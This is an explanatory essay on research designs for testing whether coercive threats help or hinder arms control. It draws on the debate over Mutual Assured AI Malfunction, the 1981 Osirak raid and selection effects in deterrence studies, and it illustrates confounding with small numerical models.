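# Research designs for testing whether coercive threats help or hinder arms control

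## What is the dispute about threats and arms control?

Arms control means agreed limits on developing, holding or using a military capability, usually with some way to check that the parties comply. A standard example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. A coercive threat is a statement or act that promises harm unless the target does something or refrains from doing it, as when one government tells another to close an enrichment plant or see it bombed. Governments often use both with the same rival, and scholars of international relations disagree about how the two interact. Some hold that a rival bargains seriously only when it fears what will happen if it doesn't, while others hold that threats drive weapons programs into secrecy and leave nobody willing to believe a promise.

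The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). One draft treaty, published in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is meant to halt AI development before it produces systems that could automate AI research. In early September 2026, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that an Obama-era national security adviser had called for the United States to consider attacking Chinese data centres before China reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Later that month China's president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to Washington. Cory Alpert described the visit as a chance to agree on guard rails for AI in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026). Whether talk of strikes makes such an agreement more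 or less likely is a causal question.

### The case for threats

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known argument that threats can lead to limits on AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state that built superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) alone might dominate every rival, and a state that lost control of it might destroy them, so rivals would sabotage the project in either case. Once every government expects this, trying to build it alone no longer looks worthwhile. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself.

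MAIM is mostly a scheme of deterrence, which means using a threat to stop a target from doing something it has not yet done. For example, the United States hints that it might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. But making a rival halt a project already under way, or admit inspectors it has so far kept out, is compellence, which means using a threat to make a target stop or undo something it is already doing. The textbook example is President Kennedy's demand in October 1962 that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. A government usually has to yield to a compellent threat publicly, whereas it can yield to a deterrent threat by doing nothing, without anyone knowing that it yielded.

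Hendrycks and his co-authors have little faith in treaties that rely on goodwill. Armed forces want the capabilities that a pause would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Such treaties lack verification, which is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Disputes over verification have blocked agreements before. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963, only the number of on-site inspections separated the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban. The treaty the two governments signed that summer still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

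Proponents argue that the threat of sabotage can support arms control in ways that goodwill cannot. It would give a state leverage to demand inspections, because a rival that wants to protect its everyday AI services from attack has to show that they are only everyday services. The rival would also have a reason to agree, since openness lowers the chance that somebody attacks its data centres by mistake. If the two sides reached an agreement, each could already punish cheating with sabotage.

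Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) made the link to arms control explicit in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, calling deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that wary governments will not accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and that no government will hurry to build the means to do this without a strong reason, which fear of sabotage provides. They picture states beginning with their own spying and threats, then later replacing some of this with international inspection.

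Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend MAIM because it stabilises the situation without long treaty negotiations, but a standoff that works without a treaty gives governments less reason to negotiate one. They answer that the standoff is not meant to last for decades, and they want some formal understandings early on, such as an agreement that neither side will fortify its data centres. Still, the claim that threats keep the peace and the claim that they produce agreements need separate evidence.

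### The objections

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND published an early critique in March 2025, which Mazarr later restated in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat is hard to believe because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a believable threat might fail. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, the three point out that a government that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program a rival has wrecked, so it has little reason to stop. David Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that sabotage would probably delay a project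 without ending it, and that a delay matters little compared with the hope of lasting dominance.

A state that makes a threat also has to worry about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American AI dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might run the risk, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if it could see that the other side's AI was improving itself at a runaway pace. If they are right, the threat is most credible late in the race, when there is least time to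 negotiate.

Another question is where to draw a red line, a stated or understood threshold whose crossing is meant to trigger a response. Wildeford and Delaney observe that a missile launch is unmistakable, but AI progress comes in small steps, and a rival can keep taking one more. Abecassis argues that the plan is circular because a state is supposed to threaten sabotage to win inspections but needs inspections to know when the threat applies. The one way out he sees is to threaten assets unconnected with dangerous AI. But he calls this a kind of blackmail that states have reason to resist, and warns that openness extracted this way would need the closest scrutiny before anyone trusted it.

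Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines need not be precise. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as one red line clear enough to start from, and expect states to monitor it through espionage until a better method exists. This reduces the circularity only to the extent that espionage works. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

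The two sides would draw opposite conclusions if a threatened country hardened its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney say the United States could respond to a Chinese threat against its projects by promising massive retaliation, hardening them, and making it difficult for China to tell how far they had progressed. They add that a president who negotiated under such a threat might seem to be giving in to blackmail, though anti-war feeling could instead favor negotiating. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect some hardening, but they count it as a gain because it diverts the rival's money from research and reveals its intentions.

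A threat also works only if the target believes it will avoid the threatened harm by complying. Convincing it of this is called assurance. In 1962 Kennedy paired his demand with a pledge not to invade Cuba. Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), warns that threats and assurance can conflict. A state cannot make its AI industry as hard as possible to attack and also leave it exposed to show good faith, and promises, like threats, may not be believed. Mazarr would begin with assurance, by having the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. He regards such pledges as a baseline that could not solve the problem alone, and his strategy centres on resilience, which means preparing American society and infrastructure to withstand attacks and other harm from AI.

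Hendrycks and Khoja answer that complaints about MAIM are often complaints about any race to superintelligence, because bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to strike early whether or not anyone had announced a doctrine. The dispute is then about what would have happened without the threat, all else being equal. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the question is what Moscow would have done had Kennedy merely protested. Hendrycks and Khoja compare declared threats with a world of undeclared and disorderly sabotage, and declared threats look like an improvement. Mazarr compares them with a world in which progress is gradual and uneven and neither government yet sees a moment of decisive defeat approaching. In that comparison, the doctrine creates much of the danger it is supposed to manage. Rendall and colleagues lend Mazarr some support, since they judge that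 China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

Some writers do not fit either camp. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, favour cooperation but leave room for carefully crafted deterrence. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict over AI by making the American AI industry more resilient, without trying to restrict the pace of development. A researcher who counts every mention of "deterrence" as support for threat-backed limits will overcount that support.

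### How threats could help or harm

A small model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows where the disagreement lies. Two governments each decide whether to pause or advance an AI program. Each receives *C* if both pause and *R* if both advance. If only one advances, it receives *T* and the other receives *S*. The model assumes *T* > *C* > *R* > *S*, so without an agreement both advance, although both would prefer a mutual pause. Neither will give up more than *C* − *R*, the gain from cooperating, for verification.

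The model contains no threats, but adding one takes little algebra. Suppose that a government which races suffers harm *H* with probability *q*. Suppose too that a government which pauses suffers the same harm with probability *r*, because its rival breaks a promise or misreads the evidence. The ceiling then becomes

*C* − *R* + (*q* − *r*)*H*.

If *C* = 3, *R* = 2 and *H* = 4, the ceiling without a threat is 1. With a threat, it rises to 3 if racing brings harm half the time (*q* = 0.5) and pausing never does (*r* = 0). It stays at 1 if harm is equally likely either way. If harm is more likely for a government that pauses, the ceiling falls below 1 and the threat makes agreement harder to reach. The threat can also help enforce a deal. With *T* = 4 and the same *q* and *r*, it cuts the reward for cheating from 4 to 2, below the 3 that a government gets from an honest pause.

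Supporters of MAIM mostly have *q* in mind. Critics doubt that *q* is large, suspect that *r* is larger than supporters think, and add that threats make verification harder by leading states to hide their programs. The model also treats each government as a single actor with fixed preferences, so it leaves out some proposed harms that come from politics inside the target state. The table lists the main mechanisms and what researchers should be able to observe if each is at work.

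| Mechanism | How the threat acts | What researchers should see |
|---|---|---|
| **Threats help** | | |
| Higher cost of continuing | The target expects to lose its program or suffer elsewhere, so limits look cheaper than carrying on. | The target slows work or offers talks after the threat, most of all where its program is most exposed. |
| Revealed resolve | The target had doubted that its rival cared enough to act, and a costly threat corrects the mistake. | Concessions follow threats that cost the threatener something, such as troop movements, and seldom follow cheap words. |
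| Enforceable limits | Each side signs because it expects cheats to suffer. | Agreements with a standing threat behind them have fewer violations, and they fray when the threat lapses. |
| **Threats harm** | | |
| Secrecy and hardening | The target protects its program and stops thinking of it as something to trade. | Concealment and fortification increase after the threat, and inspectors lose access. |
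| Distrust of promises | The target doubts that compliance will bring safety. | Talks break down over guarantees and the order of steps even when the sides are close on the limits themselves. |
| Stronger hardliners | Officials who favoured a deal now look naive. | Moderates lose posts or go quiet, and the program's budget grows. |
| Walking out | The target refuses to bargain under duress. | Meetings stop soon after the threat and resume once the threatener softens it. |

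These mechanisms can operate together. A government may send negotiators abroad while digging tunnels at home, and a threat may bring a quick concession followed by years of concealment, so a study's conclusion can depend on how long it follows a case. Concealment alone also doesn't show that threats cause secrecy. Mazarr's own plan renounces threats against AI programs but still includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure. Concealment would be poor evidence for that effect if it began before a threat or grew just as fast in countries nobody had threatened.

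### Why a simple comparison misleads

Threatened and unthreatened weapons programs are hard to compare because governments do not issue threats at random. They threaten the programs that alarm them most, which belong largely to the regimes least inclined to bargain. A difference in how often the two groups end in agreed limits may therefore reflect the regimes rather than the threats.

Suppose that fifty programs belong to determined states and fifty to hesitant ones. Without threats, 10 per cent of the determined states and 60 per cent of the hesitant ones accept limits. A threat raises the rate by ten percentage points in both groups, and rivals threaten forty of the determined states but only ten of the hesitant ones. Of the fifty threatened states, eight determined and seven hesitant ones accept limits, or 30 per cent. Of the fifty others, one determined and twenty-four hesitant ones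 accept limits, or 50 per cent. Comparing these overall rates would make threats appear to lower the chance of agreement by twenty percentage points, even though they raise it by ten in each group.

Determination is the confounder in this example, a factor that influences both whether a threat is made and how things turn out. A program's closeness to a working bomb can also be a confounder. The error can run the other way if leaders threaten only rivals they expect to back down, which makes threats look more effective than they are. Researchers can correct for a confounder they can measure, but determination is hard to measure because governments conceal and exaggerate it for advantage, and the records that might reveal it often stay secret for decades.

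The best successes of deterrence may leave no record, because a state that feared the response and never began a program seldom appears on any list. Crises that became public are a selected group for related reasons. Evidence is even scarcer for AI, since there are no finished cases in which one state threatened another's AI program and the two then did or did not agree on limits. Researchers therefore have to draw most of their evidence from nuclear programs, which are easier to see and to distinguish from civilian industry.

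## What counts as a threat, and what counts as success?

Researchers can read the same nuclear records and still disagree about whether threats work because they count different things as threats and successes. One may count every angry speech as a threat and every meeting as progress, while another may count only ultimatums as threats and only limits confirmed by inspectors as success. Each has chosen a treatment (the act whose effect the study measures), an outcome, a comparison and a length of time to follow each case.

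### Which acts count as threats

A private warning reaches only the target government, which can then give way unnoticed. A public threat also reaches voters, generals and allies, which makes it harder for the leader who made it to back down and for the leader who received it to comply. A threatened sanction works through fear of a loss, but once a government imposes it, the two sides bargain over relief. For example, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran several times, and most of them ended after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015.

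Covert sabotage does damage without a public demand. In 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly a joint American and Israeli project, destroyed many of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. At first, a government may not know who carried out such an attack, as it usually would after an open strike, or what would make the attacks stop.

Sabotage and strikes are not threats in the strict sense. A bombed reactor stops working whatever its owner decides, so the resulting delay reflects physical damage and is very little evidence of persuasion. These acts work as threats only to the extent that the target expects more of them.

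Even strikes can differ as treatments, because the attacker may or may not claim responsibility. Prime Minister Menachem Begin openly claimed Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, but Israel did not claim responsibility when it destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Amos Yadlin argues in *The Begin Doctrine* (Institute for National Security Studies, Israel, 2018) that this silence let Syria's president deny the attack and spared him the need to retaliate.

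The number of cases also depends on the definition. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer writes that there have arguably been only three discriminate attacks on nuclear facilities, excluding the bombing of nuclear sites during the Iran–Iraq War and the 1991 Gulf War. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, include wartime raids and count sixteen attacks between 1942 and 2007. They find that the peacetime attacks delayed the target's program modestly and the wartime attacks delayed it less, often because the bombs missed or the attacker did not know where to aim. An average over all sixteen would therefore understate the effect of peacetime attacks and overstate the effect of wartime ones.

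Governments rarely use one policy tool at a time, so Petrovics, in *The Right Tool for the Job*, records sanctions, military threats, diplomatic overtures and security agreements separately for each country seeking nuclear weapons. She argues that a target considers more than the immediate harm or benefit and takes the choice of tool as evidence of the sender's intentions. If she is right, a study that treats all pressure as one category will fail to distinguish acts that frighten a government from acts that only cost it money.

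### Threats before an agreement and threats that enforce one

The test of success is whether the rival signs when a threat is meant to compel it to join an agreement, and whether the parties comply and remain in the agreement when a threat is meant to deter cheating on an existing one.

MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains an unusually explicit threat against cheats. Under Article XII, a party with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military attacks on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, it must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties promise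 not to retaliate. An executive council, initially the United States and China, reviews each action for misuse. The drafters call this deterrence regime "core" to the agreement's effectiveness.

Article XII also applies to states that never joined and to states that have withdrawn. It puts pressure on them to join, since members may keep using their AI chips under inspection. A researcher would have to record the clause as two different treatments, depending on whether the target state is a member.

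Pooling threats written into an agreement with ultimatums would mislead. If a study found that rivals with agreed limits often threaten each other with punishment, the reason might be that negotiators wrote those threats into the text, in which case the agreement produced the threats. A state that has consented to a threat, and can make the same threat against every other party, may also respond quite differently from a state that has just received an ultimatum.

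### A ladder of outcomes

"Arms control succeeded" can mean anything from a first meeting to decades of restraint. The table lists the main possibilities, from easiest to hardest to achieve.

| Outcome | What the researcher records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Talks opened | Officials meet to discuss the weapon or technology. | American and Soviet negotiators began talks on strategic arms in 1969. |
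| Confidence-building measures | The parties share information or set up ways to communicate, without limiting what they build. | Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in 1963. |
| Signed limits | The parties promise not to develop, hold or use something. | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system. |
| Verified compliance | Inspectors or other means of checking confirm that the parties keep the promise. | Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, inspectors monitored former missile plants. |
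| Limits that last | The parties still comply after governments and circumstances have changed. | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970, although North Korea left it. |

An agreement can succeed at one level and fail at the next. The Soviet Union ratified the ban on biological weapons but kept making them in secret. The INF Treaty would count as a success in a study that ended before 2019, when the United States withdrew, citing Russian violations.

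A hotline limits no weapons, so it is not arms control. The 1963 hotline made an accidental war less likely while the United States and the Soviet Union went on building missiles. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) takes a similar view of the AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026, because neither restrains development or comes with verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. The distinction matters for a study of threats because a frightening crisis could easily produce both a hotline and a larger arsenal, and counting the hotline as arms control would record that mixed result as a success.

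The scale also needs to include outcomes worse than no agreement. Petrovics criticises earlier work for recording only whether a policy succeeded or failed, which groups a program that continues unchanged with one that speeds up in response to pressure. But her own measure of "roll-back" counts even small steps away from a bomb, so a country could score as a success while keeping most of its program.

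### Compared with what, and for how long?

A threat can look helpful or harmful depending on the alternative. If 20 per cent of governments accepted limits when nobody threatened them, 30 per cent after a public threat and 45 per cent after an offer of aid and security guarantees, the threat would raise the rate by ten percentage points compared with doing nothing and lower it by fifteen compared with the offer. A president choosing between a threat and an offer needs the second comparison, while most arguments about whether "threats work" are based on the first. A threat can also be compared with a milder one, which is often the realistic alternative because governments facing a rival's weapons program seldom say nothing.

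The period a study covers matters as much, since years of concealment can follow a quick concession. A ten-year window would capture both, but it would also include wars, elections and changes of leader unrelated to the threat.

### The Osirak case

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981 shows how much these choices matter. France had agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq the 70-megawatt research reactor. Iraq had signed the NPT, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had the right to inspect the reactor. But Saddam Hussein, then vice president, had publicly called the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and irradiating uranium in a reactor produces plutonium, one of the two usual materials for a bomb.

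Bennett Ramberg's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, published by the Arms Control Association, lists the kinds of pressure Israel tried before it attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor: private appeals to France, leaks to the press, a warning that failed diplomacy could bring "other actions", the bombing of reactor parts in a French warehouse in 1979, and the assassination of three scientists. None of it stopped the project. Much of the pressure fell on France and on European suppliers, so it is weak evidence of how Iraq would have answered a direct threat. Eight Israeli F-16s then destroyed the reactor before it had begun to operate.

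Those who call the raid a success argue that it delayed Iraq's bomb. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at up to fifteen years. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, argued that the raid kept Saddam from having a bomb in time for the Gulf War, after which he never got another chance. Jeremy Tamsett, who made the most detailed defence of this view, stressed that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, a harder route. Yadlin adds that later wars kept Iraq from rebuilding for far longer than engineers would have predicted.

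Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak*. She agrees that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but concludes that it also triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, and that by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, quote her judgement that the raid's most important consequence was the "transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts.

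Reiter (2005) reports in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that in September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, his leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned, and told him Iraq needed something to deter the Israelis. Iraq's nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the NPT because Jafar advised that leaving would reveal its intentions.

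The same history therefore gives different codes depending on what the researcher records and when.

| What the researcher records | June 1982, a year after the raid | January 1991, as the Gulf War began |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor | Success: it is in ruins. | Success: France never rebuilt it. |
| An Iraqi bomb | None, but one was unlikely so soon. | None, which is a success only if Iraq would otherwise have had one. |
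| The effort to build a bomb | Failure: Saddam has ordered a secret program. | Failure: the program is many times larger and is learning to enrich uranium. |
| Membership of the NPT | No change. | No change. |
| Compliance with the NPT | Apparently good, since inspectors see nothing wrong. | Failure: Iraq is hiding a weapons program. |

Most of the argument is about the bomb, and it depends on what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. Estimates of how much plutonium Iraq could have made each year were about 1 kilogram (the CIA), 2 (Iraq's own scientists), 4 (France) and 8 (Israel), while Tamsett assumed 25. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, so making enough for one bomb would have taken at least five years at the CIA's rate but under eight months at Israel's.

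All these figures apply only if nobody interfered, and Reiter thinks France would have. To make one bomb's worth of plutonium, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times while French technicians on site filed daily reports. France could then have cut off the fuel. Critics of inspection pointed out that Iraq had shut inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

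He also argues that Iraq had not solved the problems of building a working weapon by 1991, such as shaping the explosives that compress the core, and would have faced them with either material. If so, Iraq would have had no bomb in 1991 even without the raid, and the absence of one is not evidence that the raid worked. Yadlin's point about later wars has the same problem. The 1991 war interrupted the program, and inspectors then dismantled what the bombers had missed, but this supports the case for the raid only if Iraq would have had a bomb before the war began without the raid.

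The case against the raid also has weak points. Reiter thinks the claim that Iraq's weapons program began only after the attack is probably overstated, and he reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. But his source for that order is Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom several colleagues and a former weapons inspector accused of exaggerating. The raid was also not the only cause of Iraq's turn to secret enrichment. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the official American report on Iraq's weapons, which attributes the turn both to the reactor's destruction and to Iraq's failure to replace it. If France had rebuilt Osirak under inspection, Saddam might have had less reason to start again in secret, or he might have run both programs at once.

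On balance, the evidence favours Braut-Hegghammer's reading of the period up to 1991, that the raid removed a reactor poorly suited to making bombs and left Iraq with a larger effort that inspectors could not see. However, Carpenter and Grufman report her warning against using Iraq to predict the effect of other strikes. She suggests that governments with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive, while those that have mastered the technology may speed up their programmes. The strikes on Iran raise the same coding problem. Stanford FSI's *The JCPOA was flawed, but it bought time* describes the air campaigns of June 2025 and February 2026 as doing significant but temporary damage without a longer-term resolution.

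A study can avoid much of this confusion by stating the effect it is estimating in one sentence. For Osirak, the sentence might be, "The raid moved the date of Iraq's first possible bomb by X years, compared with leaving the reactor under French and IAEA inspection." For threats and arms control, it might be, "If a rival publicly threatens to attack a government that is seeking its first nuclear weapon, instead of warning it privately, the chance that the government accepts inspected limits within five years and still keeps them after ten changes by X percentage points."

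## Why do crises that escalated give a biased picture?

Crises are the easiest cases to find because newspapers, memoirs and diplomatic archives cover them at length. But a collection of crises leaves out rivals that a threat deterred from starting one. In the 1980s and 1990s, political scientists argued over how much this omission matters, using crises in which one country tried to protect another from attack. None of those crises was about arms control, but the same problem arises in any study of weapons programs that looks only at governments that had already started one.

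### One set of crises, two success rates

The argument depends on a distinction between general and immediate deterrence. General deterrence means deterring any challenge from arising, as the American commitment to defend West Germany did during the Cold War when there was no crisis. Immediate deterrence means deterring an attack after a rival has made a challenge, for instance by sending warships after the rival issues an ultimatum. Political scientists call either kind "extended" when the threat protects a third country.

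Huth and Russett's *What Makes Deterrence Work?* collected 54 cases of extended deterrence between 1900 and 1980. Their revised 1988 set has 58 crises between 1885 and 1983. In each one, a challenger threatened another state and a defender warned the challenger off. They counted the warning as a failure if the fighting that followed killed more than about 200 people, or if the defender made major concessions under threat of force. The warning succeeded in 34 of the 58 crises, or 59 per cent.

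Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, re-examined 67 cases from the two versions. They accepted only ten as genuine attempts at extended immediate deterrence and found at most two successes among them. These were an American warning that kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964 and an Egyptian warning that held Israel back from attacking Syria in May 1967. Huth and Russett rejected both. The United States had threatened to cut off economic aid, not to use force, and Israel attacked Syria the following month.

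The two teams agreed that deterrence succeeds when a state considers an attack but gives it up because a defender has persuaded it that the consequences would be too severe. They disagreed about how to tell what a challenger had intended. Huth and Russett relied on conduct, such as public threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted documents and historians' judgements showing that the challenger seriously meant to attack and that the defender seriously meant to resist. Where they found no such evidence, they usually dropped the case.

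Turkey in 1946 is a typical example. The Soviet Union was pressing Turkey for a share in control of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and the United States backed Turkey. Huth and Russett counted this as a deterrence success, citing British intelligence reports on Soviet military movements that March. Lebow and Stein found no evidence that Moscow was planning an attack, and cited historians who describe the pressure as purely diplomatic. If they are right, the United States had no attack to deter.

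Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, replied that documents on intentions do not exist for several of the crises. They also objected that a sample containing only serious challengers is the wrong one for finding out when deterrence succeeds. The second objection is a good one, because a researcher who removes bluffers also removes the cases where deterrence succeeded by making a bluffer retreat. But if the sample includes every hostile gesture, researchers would credit defenders with stopping attacks that nobody had planned.

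### Why credible threats can fail more often

Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, traces the gap between the two results to a theory both teams shared, that a threat is more likely to deter when it is more credible, meaning the target thinks the threatener would carry it out. Fearon accepts this for general deterrence but expects the reverse among crises that have already begun.

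Fearon's account follows a crisis through four decisions. The challenger first chooses whether to make a threat, already knowing a good deal about the defender's alliances, past behaviour and interests. If it does, the defender chooses whether to respond with its own threat. The challenger then decides whether to go ahead, and if it does, the defender decides whether to fight. Leaders who back down after a public threat suffer political damage, which Fearon calls an audience cost. A challenger that would not fight therefore has good reason to avoid a crisis with a defender that will probably resist, while one that would fight has less reason to do so.

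Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose a challenger gains 1 if the defender gives way. If the defender stands firm, the challenger can back down, which costs 1, or fight. Fighting would cost an opportunist 3, so it would back down. Fighting would cost a determined challenger only 0.2, so it would fight. Let *p* be the chance, as the challenger sees it before the crisis, that the defender will stand firm. Making the threat is then worth

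(1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* to the opportunist, and

(1 − *p*) − 0.2*p* = 1 − 1.2*p* to the determined challenger.

If *p* is 0.3, the expected payoffs are 0.4 and 0.64, so both types of challenger make the threat. If *p* is 0.7, they are −0.4 and 0.16, so only the determined challenger does. If the two types are equally common, half the challengers back down when the less credible defender stands firm, but none do when the more credible defender, who faces half as many challenges, stands firm. A researcher who looked only at the crises would see more credible defenders failing more often.

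Fearon argues that in any single crisis, a more credible warning is more likely to work than a less credible one. The pattern reverses only when a researcher compares different crises, because the credible defenders in the sample face more determined opponents. According to Fearon, the defender's credibility does not offset the challenger's determination, because the challenger already took that credibility into account when it decided to make its threat.

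Fearon's argument would explain Lebow and Stein's result. They kept only the crises in which both sides clearly meant what they threatened, and in those crises a warning was least likely to work. Their success rate would therefore be low even if threats prevented most challenges. Lebow concludes more broadly that deterrence is by its nature a seriously flawed strategy. He and Stein attribute many failures to psychology, since leaders under strong pressure to act may ignore a warning or react violently to it. The ten cases cannot separate this explanation from Fearon's, because strongly motivated challengers would be expected to press on under either one.

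Germany's behaviour in two crises illustrates Fearon's argument. In late 1902 Germany began using gunships to make Venezuela pay its debts, after American officials had indicated they would not object as long as nobody took territory. President Theodore Roosevelt then gathered a large fleet in the Caribbean and hinted at trouble. Germany accepted arbitration, although Fearon doubts that the hints were a reliable sign that Roosevelt would go to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought it about as likely as not that Russia would fight if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, and he backed Austria-Hungary anyway. Russia's mobilisation convinced him that Russia would fight, but he did not retreat, because he had accepted that risk at the start.

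*Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) had earlier tested the argument on all 58 crises. Because an alliance is public before a crisis begins, allied defenders should be more likely to fight, and their warnings should be more likely to fail. Both patterns appear, but the simple correlations are weak (0.17 for fighting and −0.12 for success, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The link between alliances and failure becomes statistically significant once Fearon controls for other factors. Trade does not fit the argument, because defenders that traded heavily with the threatened state were more likely to fight for it, but their warnings were also more likely to succeed.

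Fearon also has to explain why defenders with nuclear weapons did better in the 24 crises after 1945, succeeding in 12 of 15 cases while other defenders succeeded in 2 of 9. He finds at most two crises in which a nuclear threat might have persuaded the challenger to back off. He thinks that challengers avoided anything a nuclear power clearly cared about and made threats over lesser interests, as Guatemala did when it threatened the British colony of Belize. Such challengers were easy to turn back. His argument therefore links a defender's strength with success and its visible commitment with failure, so testing it depends on correctly classifying each measure as one of strength or commitment. This leaves some room to fit the theory to the record afterwards.

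Many crises also end in a bargain, which makes them hard to classify as successes or failures. At Munich in 1938, Hitler put off attacking Czechoslovakia, partly because he feared war with Britain and France, and in return he received the Sudetenland, the country's German-speaking borderland. Huth and Russett coded this as a failure of deterrence, while Lebow and Stein at first called it a partial success. Danilovic (2001), in *Conceptual and Selection Bias Issues in Deterrence*, built a new set of crises covering 1895 to 1985 and added compromise as a midpoint. She also framed her hypotheses to allow for what challengers believed beforehand, which no data set records. Compromise was the only outcome strongly linked to the balance of power, and a simple count of successes and failures would have missed that link. Arms control studies face the same risk, since most negotiated limits are compromises.

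### Hidden successes and hidden harm

Imagine 100 states that might seek nuclear weapons. Eighty of them depend on a great power for trade or protection, and twenty do not. The great power announces that it will punish any state that starts a weapons program.

| | Dependent states (80) | Other states (20) | All states (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would start a program without the threat | 40 | 10 | 50 |
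| Start a program despite the threat | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Programs the threat prevents | 36 | 0 | 36 |

The threat prevents 36 of 50 programs, or 72 per cent. Suppose a researcher studies only the fourteen programs that began under the threat and finds that two of those governments later gave in. The success rate would be 14 per cent, but it would cover only governments that the threat had already failed to deter, and ten of the fourteen had little to fear from it. Nicholas Miller has reported a similar pattern for American nuclear sanctions, and Daniel Drezner for economic coercion more generally.

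A president who is deciding whether to keep the standing threat needs the 72 per cent figure, and a president facing one of the fourteen programs needs the 14 per cent figure. The example doesn't show that threats work in general, because we know about the 36 prevented programs only because the example states what would have happened without the threat. In real cases, a supporter of threats could claim any number of prevented programs, and many of the quiet states may never have wanted a bomb.

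Selection can also make a harmful threat look useful. Suppose that, without threats, 30 of 60 pairs of rivals open talks on limiting arms and 15 reach an agreement. With threats, only 10 of the 60 open talks and 7 agree. The share of talks that end in agreement rises from 50 to 70 per cent, but the number of agreements falls by more than half. A researcher who studied only the talks would conclude that threats made them more productive, when the threats had kept pairs that were less likely to agree from negotiating.

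The threats may not have helped even the pairs that still met. Suppose that without threats the ten easiest pairs would have reached 8 agreements and the other twenty pairs 7. Then the threats prevented all 7 agreements among the difficult pairs and one among the easy pairs, so they did harm in both groups even though the success rate among pairs that met went up.

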